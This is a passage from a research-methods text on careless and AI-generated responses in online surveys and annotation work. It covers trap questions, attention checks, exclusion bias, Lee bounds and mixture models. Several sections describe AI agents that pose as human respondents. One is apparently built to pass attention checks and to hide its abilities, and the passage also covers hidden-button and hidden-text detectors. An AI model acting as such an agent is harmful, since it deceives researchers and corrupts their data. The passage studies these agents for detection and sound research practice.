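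Prolific, which runs a direct panel, paid for this study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the authors, including Gordon, work at Prolific and that a third used to advise it. The researchers recruited only people with high approval ratings, so a study open to everyone might get worse data. The ranking is believable, since Kay found a similar gap between platforms in a study funded by a college.

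### Opt-in panels

Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up to take surveys for small rewards, often after seeing an advertisement or an email. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, is the most detailed recent test. In November 2024, the center surveyed 11,114 American adults from Lucid, a marketplace of such panels. Mercer uses "bogus respondents" to mean people who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish quickly and collect the reward. The term covers most careless respondents and also people who lie about who they are.

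The survey contained four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Of the respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network the researchers had made up, and 9% said that in 2023 they had received money from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one trap question. Any single question would have identified only between a third and just over half of these people.

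The share of respondents counted as bogus depends on the method used to find them. Mercer compared the traps with two other methods on the same sample. The traps flagged 18% of respondents, while Sentry, an automated screening service from CloudResearch, flagged 48%, most often for a poor written answer. The third method was to ask for people's names and addresses and look them up in a commercial list of voters. It excluded the 64% who refused or could not be found.

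The next table shows what happened to the survey after each method had removed the people it flagged.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
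| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The traps and Sentry improved the data by similar amounts, but Sentry removed more than twice as many people. Many of those it removed had therefore probably given usable answers, at least to multiple-choice questions. Filtering by the voter list made the data worse because it mostly removed careful people who wanted to keep their addresses private. Of those who refused to give their details, 3% said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give them.

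The last row shows that removing bad respondents can also make an estimate less accurate. Trump had won the election two weeks earlier, but every method of screening moved the survey further toward Harris. The genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, and the bogus ones had partly offset this by favoring Trump. They favored Trump whether his name came first or second, so they were not just clicking on the first option. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, similar respondents had favored Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer's explanation is that many of them name the winner. Careless participants could similarly distort a comparison of chatbots if they can see the models' names and pick the most famous.

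The careless share also differs by the age and ethnicity that respondents report. The average advantage of being listed first was 11 points among those who said they were 18 to 29, 12 points among those who said they were Hispanic, and 3 points among those who said they were 65 or older. Mercer thinks that bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers are looking for such people, and that many of these claims are false. If a study on an opt-in panel found that young people were more divided about a chatbot than older people, the difference in carelessness alone might explain the result.

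Panels that recruit people at random from a list of the whole population largely avoid the problem, because nobody can sign up to earn rewards. In Pew's earlier study, 1% to 2% of respondents in such panels said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 8% in opt-in panels.

### Survey agents

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could complete surveys and pass the usual quality checks. Gordon and colleagues found that bots made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform they tested. The bots on Mechanical Turk were probably older scripted programs rather than AI agents, because their answers were poor. When the researchers gave the same survey to modern chatbots, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure, Retraction Watch reports.

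Gordon and colleagues used a detector that Prolific had developed. In testing, it flagged all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and none of the 124 that humans had completed. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to work on the study, objects that outsiders can't verify its results because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and had research assistants survey one group in person. They counted any respondent who failed at least one of five tests as possible AI. The tests included checks for unnatural typing and for following instructions in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see.

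| Source of participants | Number of participants | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 100 | 41.0% |

These percentages are higher than those of Gordon and colleagues, at least partly because a human can fail the tests by looking up an answer or pasting text. The samples are also small. Prolific's 6% is 12 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The 6% is also not significantly different from the result for people surveyed in person. Most differences between neighboring platforms in the table are too small to guide a choice, but the difference between Prolific and the Qualtrics panel is statistically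 significant.

Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers double the cost of any submission from an AI agent, in credits for further studies. It covers studies published after March 31, 2026 that use certain survey software and switch on Prolific's bot checks. Prolific pays only when its own check gives a submission the lowest authenticity rating, so a researcher gets nothing for an agent that the check misses, even if the researcher catches it another way. The guarantee excludes humans who paste in a chatbot's answers, and it was never meant to cover humans who don't read the questions. Both groups are probably more common on Prolific than agents are.

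### Humans who ask a chatbot

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI-assisted responses because it examines what people typed into ChatGPT while working on a study. Earlier researchers had asked participants about their AI use or tried to detect it from their answers.

Researchers had chat histories that 767 Prolific workers had donated for other research, and asked these workers for their Prolific records as well. Of these workers, 408 had usable data, and all 408 used ChatGPT at least once a week. Between December 2022 and February 2026, they made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies, or about 1,750 per worker. In 12,564 cases, the worker messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing the study. The researchers then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT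 had supplied an answer or a substantial part of one in these exchanges.

It had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). Many of these workers probably asked for help with a single question, since 40% of the submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT. The researchers found no increase over the three years.

The top 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.40%. But 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. A researcher who recruits 200 people may therefore get many who have used it on earlier studies but only one or two who use it on this one.

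Sehgal and colleagues found choices, ratings or other bounded answers in 53% of the assisted submissions, and free text in 58% (some had both). In 55%, ChatGPT supplied something only the participant could know, such as an attitude or a preference, or gave an evaluation for the participant. Prolific's optional detector for chatbot answers examines only free text, so it doesn't cover most preference labels.

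Participants risked little by using ChatGPT. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Among the assisted submissions they had approved or rejected, 60 involved a ChatGPT conversation that included instructions prohibiting AI use, and they had approved all 60. Researchers can't use approval ratings to identify people who use chatbots if nearly every submission is approved.

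The 1% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers had only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the workers also used another chatbot more than once a month. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably made the estimate higher than it would be for Prolific as a whole, and the researchers couldn't see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote. The count of submissions also includes studies that workers quit or were screened out of, where they may have had little to answer. The language model's judgments matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 submissions.

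People who volunteer their chat histories may also have less to hide. Nearly 2,900 people met the criteria for the original collection, but only 408 were in the analysis. Among the 767 who donated their chats, those who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. This suggests that asking for the records didn't favor people who used ChatGPT less, but the comparison leaves out everyone who never donated their chats.

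### Why estimates of AI use range from 0% to 35%

According to Sehgal and colleagues, earlier estimates of AI assistance ranged from 0% to 35%. Some of these are percentages of people who have ever used AI, and others are percentages of responses. For example, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants on a popular platform reported using language models to help with open-ended survey questions. That is compatible with a rate of 1% per submission, since someone who used ChatGPT for 1% of 1,750 submissions would have used it about 17 times.

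People may also underreport their AI use. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. In a list experiment, another 1,996 workers reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, so nobody could tell what any individual had done. Some lists included an extra statement about using AI, and the average count on those lists was higher by an amount that implied 14% had used it. The two estimates were not significantly different.

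Both figures look too low. About 63% of workers in this survey said they used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of these weekly users had used it on a study, the same share as among workers who donated their histories, then at least 43% of all workers had done so, three times the share in the list experiment. This gap may exist because the donors were unusual, or because many people forgot using ChatGPT on one study out of hundreds.

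The type of task matters too. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, notes that reported use of language models approaches a third in text-heavy online jobs. Veselovsky and colleagues, for example, studied workers summarizing scientific texts, a tedious task that a chatbot can do easily. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of studies are like this and 30% of their participants use AI, while 0.4% do in other studies. The overall rate would be 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4%, or about 1%. Both estimates would then be right, but the higher one would apply to someone planning a summarization study.

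Researchers also look for different signs of AI use. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were obviously a chatbot's, but people also copy text to translate it or look it up. When AI use is rare, even a fairly accurate test can overestimate it. Suppose 1% of responses are AI-assisted, and a test catches all of them but also flags 3% of the others. It would flag about 4% of responses, four times the true share, and about three-quarters of the flagged responses would have been written without AI.

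This is one reason researchers disagree about how alarming the evidence is. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected bots among the 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time experiment because several had response times like those in simulated data. In a later paper, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accepted a critic's demonstration that these signs were not enough to show that bots were present.

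Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied to the original letter with an audit that used typing speed and pasting to detect AI on one platform. They argued that contamination was "real and substantial". Sehgal and colleagues cite Westwood and Frederick's projection that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. By the mixture formula, the assisted answers would have to differ from the others by about 52 percentage points on average. That is possible if a chatbot almost always gives the same answer to a question that divides people, but most questions would be affected less.

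In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood showed only that an agent could complete a survey when someone gave it the link, not that it could open an account on a platform, build up a believable history and take part repeatedly without being noticed. They also see no sign that Westwood and Frederick took the usual steps to discourage AI use, so a typical researcher would probably see less of it. They criticize Westwood for withholding the agent's code, and Westwood and Frederick for not publishing their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. Rothschild used to advise Prolific, and one of the coauthors works there. The journal that had published Westwood's work rejected the reply, which Rothschild and colleagues then posted online.

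The objection about missing code and methods is fair, but Westwood could raise much the same objection to Prolific's secret detector. The chat histories are more direct evidence than either side's, and they support Rothschild and colleagues on how common AI assistance was on Prolific up to February 2026. They don't show what agents can do or how common agents will be next year.

### Choosing a planning value

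Before collecting data, a researcher has to assume a share c of careless respondents. For a short multiple-choice study on Prolific or Connect, 10% is a reasonable assumption. It is at the top of Sulik's range, well above what Kay's statements suggest and well below what Douglas and colleagues' stricter standard implies. Because the evidence is mixed, it is sensible to repeat the calculation with 5% and 20%.

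For an opt-in marketplace, 25% is more realistic. Mercer's trap questions caught 18% of respondents, and about 7% of the rest still gave a problematic written answer, for a total of about 24% of the original sample. If careless participants answer at random and nobody removes them, a study needs about 1.2 times as many participants when 10% are careless and 1.8 times as many when 25% are. For unscreened data from Mechanical Turk, a rate above 50% is plausible. No realistic increase in sample size would have made up for the patterned answers that Kay found.

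These values are judgments rather than measurements, and they apply to everyone who starts the study, before any exclusions. They should be higher for long or difficult tasks. A pilot with the real task is better evidence than any of these studies.

The rate of AI-assisted responses needs a separate assumption, because a chatbot's answers are seldom random. On Prolific, 1% is a good starting point for multiple-choice questions and short answers. For long written answers, a researcher who does nothing to discourage AI use should consider how the results would change if 30% of responses were AI-assisted. In one simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite, 10% AI assistance reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the same as if a tenth of the participants had answered at random.

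None of these studies sampled the annotators whom AI companies hire, often through specialist vendors, to produce preference labels. Their careless share could be lower than on Prolific, since a vendor can train them, watch their work and stop employing them, or higher, since they may compare long answers for hours every day. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance more often in longer and better-paid studies and among heavier users of ChatGPT. All three may be true of expert annotators and their work, so they may often use AI too, but this is a guess based on a different group of workers. A company that wants to know the careless share in its own labels will have to measure it.

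## Putting attention checks into a study and deciding whom to exclude

An attention check gives some evidence of whether a particular respondent was careless, which an average score can't show. Researchers use these checks to decide whose data to drop, but can mistakenly keep a careless respondent who passed or drop an attentive one who failed.

### What each kind of check detects

The simplest check is an instructed-response item, which looks like the questions around it but tells the respondent which answer to give. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with a chatbot after reading a page that described it accurately or made it sound better or worse than it was. Their rating scales included three such items, which told participants to select "Strongly Agree", "Disagree" and "Neutral". Because the three answers differ, someone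 who gives the same answer throughout can pass at most one of the items.

Researchers can also mix attention checks into the items of a labeling task. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid annotators to answer two yes/no questions about German TikTok comments, on whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Some items instead told the annotator which two answers to give. About 10 of every 100 items were checks of this kind in the qualification test, 5 in the pilot and 3 in the main round. Checks spread through a task can reveal someone who starts well and stops reading later, which a check on the first page can't do.

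A long-instruction trap hides an instruction in a block of text above a question that seems to need no explanation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, one question listed eleven news sources, and only people who read the whole text above it knew to tick just two. This kind of check detects skimming, but someone who skips the text above a familiar-looking question may still read the rest of the survey properly.

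Questions with known answers, such as Mercer's about visiting the International Space Station, catch people who click at random or say yes to everything. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* mixed simple factual questions with instructed responses. A factual question has to be so easy that anyone who reads it will get it right, or it becomes a test of knowledge. Participants who paste everything into a chatbot will still pass.

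A repeated item is a question that the respondent answers twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first answer. PRISM contained an accidental example, in which one participant rated three identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Repeated items work best for questions with a right answer or an obvious favorite, because on other questions an attentive person with no settled opinion may answer inconsistently and fail the check.

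A comprehension quiz tests whether people have understood the instructions, so it detects confusion as well as inattention. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, the task-allocation study, excluded anyone who failed its quiz three or more times. Allowing a second attempt lets confused people reread the instructions.

Response time is easy to record, but researchers need a sensible cutoff. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 493 people on Prolific to judge whether personal statements were true, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. Their rule was to remove anyone who finished more than two standard deviations faster than average, and it removed nobody. Their reported mean of 21.5 minutes and standard deviation of 51.9 put the cutoff at −82 minutes. A few very slow participants probably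 inflated the standard deviation, since the median was only 15.8 minutes. A fixed minimum, such as Kay's two seconds per statement, or a fraction of the median would avoid this problem. In the task-allocation study, the software made everyone wait five seconds before each choice, which prevents the fastest clicking but also makes careless people's times more like everyone else's.

Long runs of identical answers can be a sign of inattention, depending on the response format. Loconte and colleagues removed two people, one who gave four identical answers in a row and one who gave eight, on a slider with 101 positions, where such runs are unlikely to occur by chance. In the task-allocation study, participants chose between two buttons 63 times. Someone choosing by coin toss would have more than a 99% chance of producing a run of four or more, and many attentive people would produce one too.

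Researchers can also ask participants to justify an answer in a sentence, or they can read what participants wrote during the task. Morabito and colleagues read every participant's conversations with the chatbot and removed ten people. Six had ignored the task, for example by asking trivia questions, and four had barely used the chatbot. Free text is good evidence that the question was read, but a chatbot could easily have read it and written the answer.

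Finally, software can record how people behave in the browser. The task-allocation study excluded participants who ticked a hidden checkbox, spent a minute or more outside the study's window, left it at least five times, or hardly moved the mouse between clicks. Morabito and colleagues added a button that people couldn't see but automated programs could detect. A click on a hidden button is strong evidence of a program, but leaving the window is much weaker evidence, because a person may be consulting a chatbot or just answering a message.

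### Why failure rates vary from 1% to 39%

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments on whether a warning protects people from a chatbot that tries to change their political views. The next table compares the attention-check failure rates in these experiments with those in the other studies.

| Study | Participants from | Check | Failed |
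|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Prolific | Three simple items, no misses allowed | 4 of 424 (1%) |
| Orchinik and Rand, second experiment | Connect | Attention and bot checks | 144 of 1,555 (9%) |
| Orchinik and Rand, first experiment | Connect | Attention and bot checks | 312 of 2,361 (13%) |
| Loconte and colleagues | Prolific | Slider instructions, recall question, identical answers | 120 of 493 (24%) |
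| *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, second experiment | Prolific | Quiz and browser signals | 275 of 905 (30%) |
| *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, first experiment | Prolific | Quiz and browser signals | 107 of 344 (31%) |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Dynata panels in seven countries | Long-instruction trap | 5,608 of 14,239 (39%) |

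The rates on Prolific alone range from 1% to 31%. Some of this variation is due to recruitment, since the 424 people came from a pool that Prolific had screened for experience in evaluating AI. The checks also differed greatly. Those 424 people had to answer three easy questions, while the task-allocation researchers made their rules strict to keep out bots.

Failure rates can differ widely even on a single check. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, 28.5% of South African respondents and 52.6% of Indian respondents failed the same trap. The Indian respondents may have been less attentive, but differences in reading skill, translation and experience with such traps could also have contributed to the gap. A failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of careless respondents unless the researcher knows how often the check misclassifies people.

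### How often a check is wrong

If a check has four options, a random clicker passes it a quarter of the time. About 1 random clicker in 16 passes two such checks, and 1 in 64 passes three. In general, someone who guesses among k options passes n checks with probability (1/k)ⁿ.

Checks with more possible answers are harder to pass by luck. Loconte and colleagues used a check with two sliders and accepted positions within 2 points of the target, which is 5 of the 101 positions on each slider. A person who placed both sliders at random would pass about once in 400 attempts. Their other main check asked participants to recall the AI model's accuracy from six options, and 52 people failed it. If everyone who had forgotten the accuracy picked an option at random, about 62 people guessed and about 10 of them passed by luck.

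Attentive people sometimes fail checks too, for example because they misread an item, click on the wrong option or have a technical problem. Several of Loconte and colleagues' participants reported that the slider had moved slightly after they submitted an answer, so the researchers allowed the 2 points. If an attentive person fails each check with probability f, and failures are independent, the chance of failing at least one of n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

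The next table uses four-option checks and, as an illustration, f = 5%.

| Number of checks | Random clickers who pass them all | Attentive people who fail at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| 10 | about 1 in a million | 40.1% |

The first few checks catch nearly all the random clickers, but each additional check still removes some attentive people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recruits click at random, and the researcher excludes anyone who fails either of two checks. This removes 94 of the random clickers and 88 of the 900 attentive people, so almost half of those excluded were paying attention.

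A better rule is to use more checks and allow one miss. With five checks and one miss allowed, 1 in 64 random clickers passes, the same as with three checks and no misses allowed. But the five-check rule excludes only 2.3% of attentive people, compared with 14.3% under the three-check rule. In the example with 1,000 recruits, the five-check rule would remove 98 random clickers and 20 attentive people.

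Hakimi and colleagues required annotators to pass 80% of their checks. An annotator can miss one check and still meet this threshold only if there are at least five, because one miss out of four gives a score of 75%. The researchers dropped one annotator who passed two of three checks in the qualification test, although the single failure could have been a slip. They dropped another who passed the checks but agreed too little with the others on whether comments were negative, although this may have been an honest difference of opinion.

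In practice, failures are not fully independent. Some attentive people misread often and others rarely, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than in the table. Careless respondents also include people who read half of the items, and they will pass more often than random clickers.

A researcher who knows a check's error rates can use them to correct the failure rate. Write F for the share who fail, s for the probability that a careless person passes, and c for the careless share. Then:

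F = c × (1 − s) + (1 − c) × f

Solving for c gives:

c = (F − f) / (1 − s − f)

Suppose 12% of respondents fail a four-option check, which a careless respondent would pass 25% of the time by guessing. If attentive respondents never fail, 16% of the sample is careless. If they fail 5% of the time, 10% is careless. Because the estimate depends heavily on how often attentive people fail, it is worth measuring that rate in a pilot with people who are known to be attentive, such as colleagues or participants whom the researcher watches in person. A mixture model can sometimes estimate the careless share without separate checks.

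### Why excluding people after the treatment can create an effect

If researchers exclude participants based on something the treatment could have affected, the randomly assigned groups may no longer be comparable. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explained this problem in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It*. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) showed that it arises when researchers exclude participants who fail a manipulation check, a question about what the treatment told or showed them.

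The recall question in Loconte and colleagues' study is a check of this kind. They randomly assigned each participant to a lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and afterwards excluded people who chose the wrong figure when asked how accurate their detector was. The correct answer therefore differed between the two groups. Participants who trust AI might remember the 54% detector as more accurate than it was, and those who distrust AI might remember the 89% detector as less accurate.

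In an invented example, each group has 100 trusting people, who follow the AI's verdict 80% of the time, and 100 distrusting people, who follow it 40% of the time. The model's accuracy doesn't affect how often anyone follows it, so both groups follow the AI 60% of the time. Then 20 trusting people in the low-accuracy group and 20 distrusting people in the high-accuracy group fail the recall question. After they are excluded, the low-accuracy group follows the AI 57.8% of the time and the high-accuracy group 62.2%, a false effect of 4.4 points. Comparing failure rates would not reveal the problem, because 10% failed in each group.

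Nobody knows whether this happened in the real study. Loconte and colleagues repeated their main analysis with all 120 excluded people put back, and one result, a three-way interaction, was no longer statistically significant. In that interaction, the effect of the AI's confidence depended on both its accuracy and whether it had judged the statement a lie. They concluded that attention during the task was important, which may be right, since careless answers would dilute a real interaction. But exclusions that unbalanced the groups could have produced the same pattern. It would help to put back only the 52 people who failed the recall question. The slider instructions also came during the task, but they had nothing to do with the model's accuracy, so excluding people for failing them is less risky.

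The exclusions also left the study smaller than planned. Loconte and colleagues had calculated that they needed 454 participants, but they ended with 373. At that exclusion rate, they would have had to recruit about 600 people to keep 454.

Excluding participants can bias a comparison between groups even when the reviewers don't know who was in which group. Morabito and colleagues' reviewers did not know which description of the chatbot each participant had read, so they couldn't favor one group. But on one of the three tasks, people who had read an unflattering description sent fewer messages than those who had read a flattering one. A rule that excludes people who send only one or two messages could therefore remove more people from one group than from another. Replacing the people removed, as these researchers did, keeps the groups the same size but doesn't make them alike again. The researchers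 removed only ten people across three groups, so any bias was probably small.

Excluding participants is safer in studies where everyone experiences every condition. In the second task-allocation experiment, each participant made 21 decisions at each of three levels of stakes. Dropping a participant removed the same number of decisions from each level, so it could not unbalance the comparison, though it could still change which people the results describe.

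### How to exclude people more safely

The simplest solution is to check attention before randomization. Orchinik and Rand's participants apparently took the attention and bot checks before being randomly assigned to see a warning or not. If so, the warning can't have affected who failed, and excluding those who failed leaves the groups comparable. A check during the treatment gives better evidence of whether people read it, but researchers should use it to describe attention rather than to exclude anyone.

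An early check can't identify people who lose interest later, so in a long study it makes sense to put several checks before randomization and a few more afterwards. If more people fail the later checks in one group than in the other, the researcher has found differential inattention and should report it.

Preregistration, or publishing the exclusion rule before seeing the data, prevents researchers from choosing the exclusions that give the most interesting result. The task-allocation researchers took their cutoffs from a pilot and preregistered them, including how many times a participant could leave the window. Sometimes a rule turns out to be unfair, as with Loconte and colleagues' sliders. Researchers can reasonably change it if they report the change and explain why, as Loconte and colleagues did, and it is best to decide on the change before looking at the outcomes.

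Researchers should also report the results with and without exclusions. Lundgren and Tallberg kept everybody in their main analysis, then repeated it with only those who had passed the checks. If careless answers are random and equally common in both groups, excluding them should make the effect larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of careless answers. A much larger change, or a change of sign, suggests that the excluded people differed from the rest in some other way. Neither result is automatically correct, since the full sample includes careless answers and the restricted sample may be unbalanced.

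### Bounds on what exclusions could have done

When people drop out, there may be no answers to put back into the analysis. A researcher can then calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data.

Suppose an explanation study assigns 200 people to each group and asks each person one question. In the control group, 180 people finish and 108 (60%) answer correctly. In the explanation group, 160 finish and 104 (65%) answer correctly. The explanation seems to raise accuracy by 5 percentage points, but 40 people in that group dropped out, compared with 20 in the control group.

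Worst-case bounds are the effects you get by filling in the missing answers in the ways least and most favorable to the explanation group. If all 40 people missing from the explanation group would have been wrong and all 20 missing from the control group would have been right, the scores are 52% and 64%, an effect of −12 points. In the opposite case they are 72% and 54%, an effect of +18 points. The distance between the bounds is always the sum of the percentages missing from each group, here 20 + 10 = 30 points. These bounds require almost no assumptions, but they are often too wide to be useful.

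In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds for the effect on people who would have finished the study in either group. They assume that the treatment affects finishing in only one direction. In the example, some people may give up because of the explanation, but nobody finishes because of it. The control group's 180 finishers then include about 20 who would have given up with the explanation. Nobody knows which 20, so the researcher calculates the control group's score twice, once after removing 20 correct answers (88/160 = 55%) and once after removing 20 wrong answers (108/160 = 67.5%). The effect of the explanation is therefore between −2.5 and +10 points, before allowing for chance differences between samples. The same method works for people who fail a check after the treatment, under the same assumption.

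Orchinik and Rand's second experiment shows how much this can matter with real data. After randomization, 7.9% of the control group dropped out, compared with 11.6% of those warned which way the chatbot would argue, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Under Lee's assumption, about 4% of the people who stayed in the control group would have dropped out if warned. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. If attitude changes follow a bell curve, removing the most or least persuaded 4% moves the control group's average by about 2.2 points. The warning's effect would then be a reduction of between 1.3 and 5.7 points. Dropout alone could not explain the result, but together with sampling error it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Orchinik and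 Rand instead repeated their combined analysis of both experiments without the warned group, and the estimated reduction in persuasion hardly changed (45.9% compared with 48.1%).

### Survey agents that pass the checks

The error rates above are for humans. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether attention checks would stop an AI agent. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model and answered as an invented person of a particular age, education and income. It took each of 20 attention checks from earlier research 300 times. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, and none on 18 of the 20 checks. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, so it would also pass trap questions. It usually declined tasks that are easy for AI but too hard for most people, so those tasks didn't expose it either.

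Adding more checks of this kind would make the sample worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are such agents, the rest are attentive people, and the researcher gives everyone 20 checks and drops anyone who fails one. About 97% of the agents would remain. If attentive people fail 5% of checks, only 36% of them would remain, and the agents' share of the sample would rise from 1% to 2.7%. Westwood warns that harder puzzles would also mostly remove people with less education and non-native speakers.

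Undetected agents can also inflate a difference between experimental groups that random clicking would shrink. Westwood had the agent take part in a well-known experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy than another kind of country. The agent usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers differed by about 34 percentage points between the two kinds of country, 24 points more than in an earlier study of humans.

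The 6,000 attempts tested little besides the agent's answers. To save time, Westwood collected the answers without sending the agent through a survey website, although a separate demonstration showed it completing a survey on one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a platform would detect such an agent from its behavior, or whether the agent could get an account, which is the objection Rothschild and colleagues raised.

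Westwood recommends asking panel companies how they verify identities, how many surveys they let each person take and whether they check locations. For important studies, Westwood advises recruiting from lists of addresses or using carefully vetted panels. These proposals are sensible, but Westwood did not test them.

Prolific's detector made no mistakes in its trial, but 124 human-completed surveys are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 2%. The five tests that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used flagged a few of the people surveyed in person. Where AI agents are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them, so a flag is a good reason to look at someone's other answers but not enough to accuse them of cheating.

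There is less evidence about hidden buttons. Morabito and colleagues removed ten people, but none for clicking a hidden button. Either no agents took part or those that did avoided the button, and we can't tell which from the study.

Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, praised Gordon and colleagues' analysis to Retraction Watch but said that coordinated fraud by humans is also part of the challenge. Litman told the Association for Psychological Science about Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts, so an account's good record may belong to someone other than its current user. Checking identities at the start of each study would help, but Westwood points out that the person who passes the check may still let an agent do the rest.

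## Estimating the share of random respondents with a mixture model

A mixture model can estimate the share of random respondents without attention checks. It treats the sample as two hidden groups, one attentive and one random, and estimates the size of each group, the attentive group's accuracy, and the probability that each person belongs to each group. Attention checks use only a few items, but in a task with known answers every question gives some evidence of whether the respondent was reading, because people who guess get fewer right. The researcher has to assume how each group answers.

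### The simplest model

Suppose everyone answers n questions. Random respondents get each one right with probability g, the chance level, and attentive respondents with probability p. The number of correct answers, x, then follows a binomial distribution in each group:

B(x; n, p) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

If a share c of the sample is random, the probability that a person gets x right is:

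P(x) = c × B(x; n, g) + (1 − c) × B(x; n, p)

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over everyone in the sample. The number of options gives g, so the researcher looks for the c and p that make the likelihood as large as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability r that a person with x correct answers is random:

r = c × B(x; n, g) / P(x)

In a test of 20 four-option questions with p = 0.8 and c = 0.2, a person with 9 correct answers is random with probability 0.94, one with 10 with probability 0.55, and one with 11 with probability 0.09. Each additional correct answer divides the odds of being random by 12, so very few people are hard to classify. Classifying everyone with 10 or fewer correct answers as random would misclassify about 0.4% of random respondents and 0.3% of attentive ones.

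### Finding the best values

To work out who is random, the researcher needs c and p, but it would be easiest to estimate c and p by knowing who is random. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two problems:

1. Start with a guess for c and p.
2. Calculate r for each person from the current values (the expectation step).
3. Calculate new values, counting each person as r of a random respondent and 1 − r of an attentive one (the maximization step). The new c is the average of r. The new p is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, with each person weighted by 1 − r.
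4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

For an invented example, ten people answer 10 four-option questions, and the starting guess is c = 0.5 and p = 0.7. The expectation step gives these probabilities:

| Correct answers | People | Probability of being random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.362 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 2 | less than 0.001 |

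The ten people's probabilities of being random add up to 2.35, so the new c is 0.235. The attentive group counts as the remaining 7.65 people, who answered 76.5 questions and got 59.1 right, so the new p is 0.773. A second round gives c = 0.228 and p = 0.771, and with further rounds the estimates settle at about 0.226 and 0.77. The person with 5 correct answers ends up with a 28% probability of being random.

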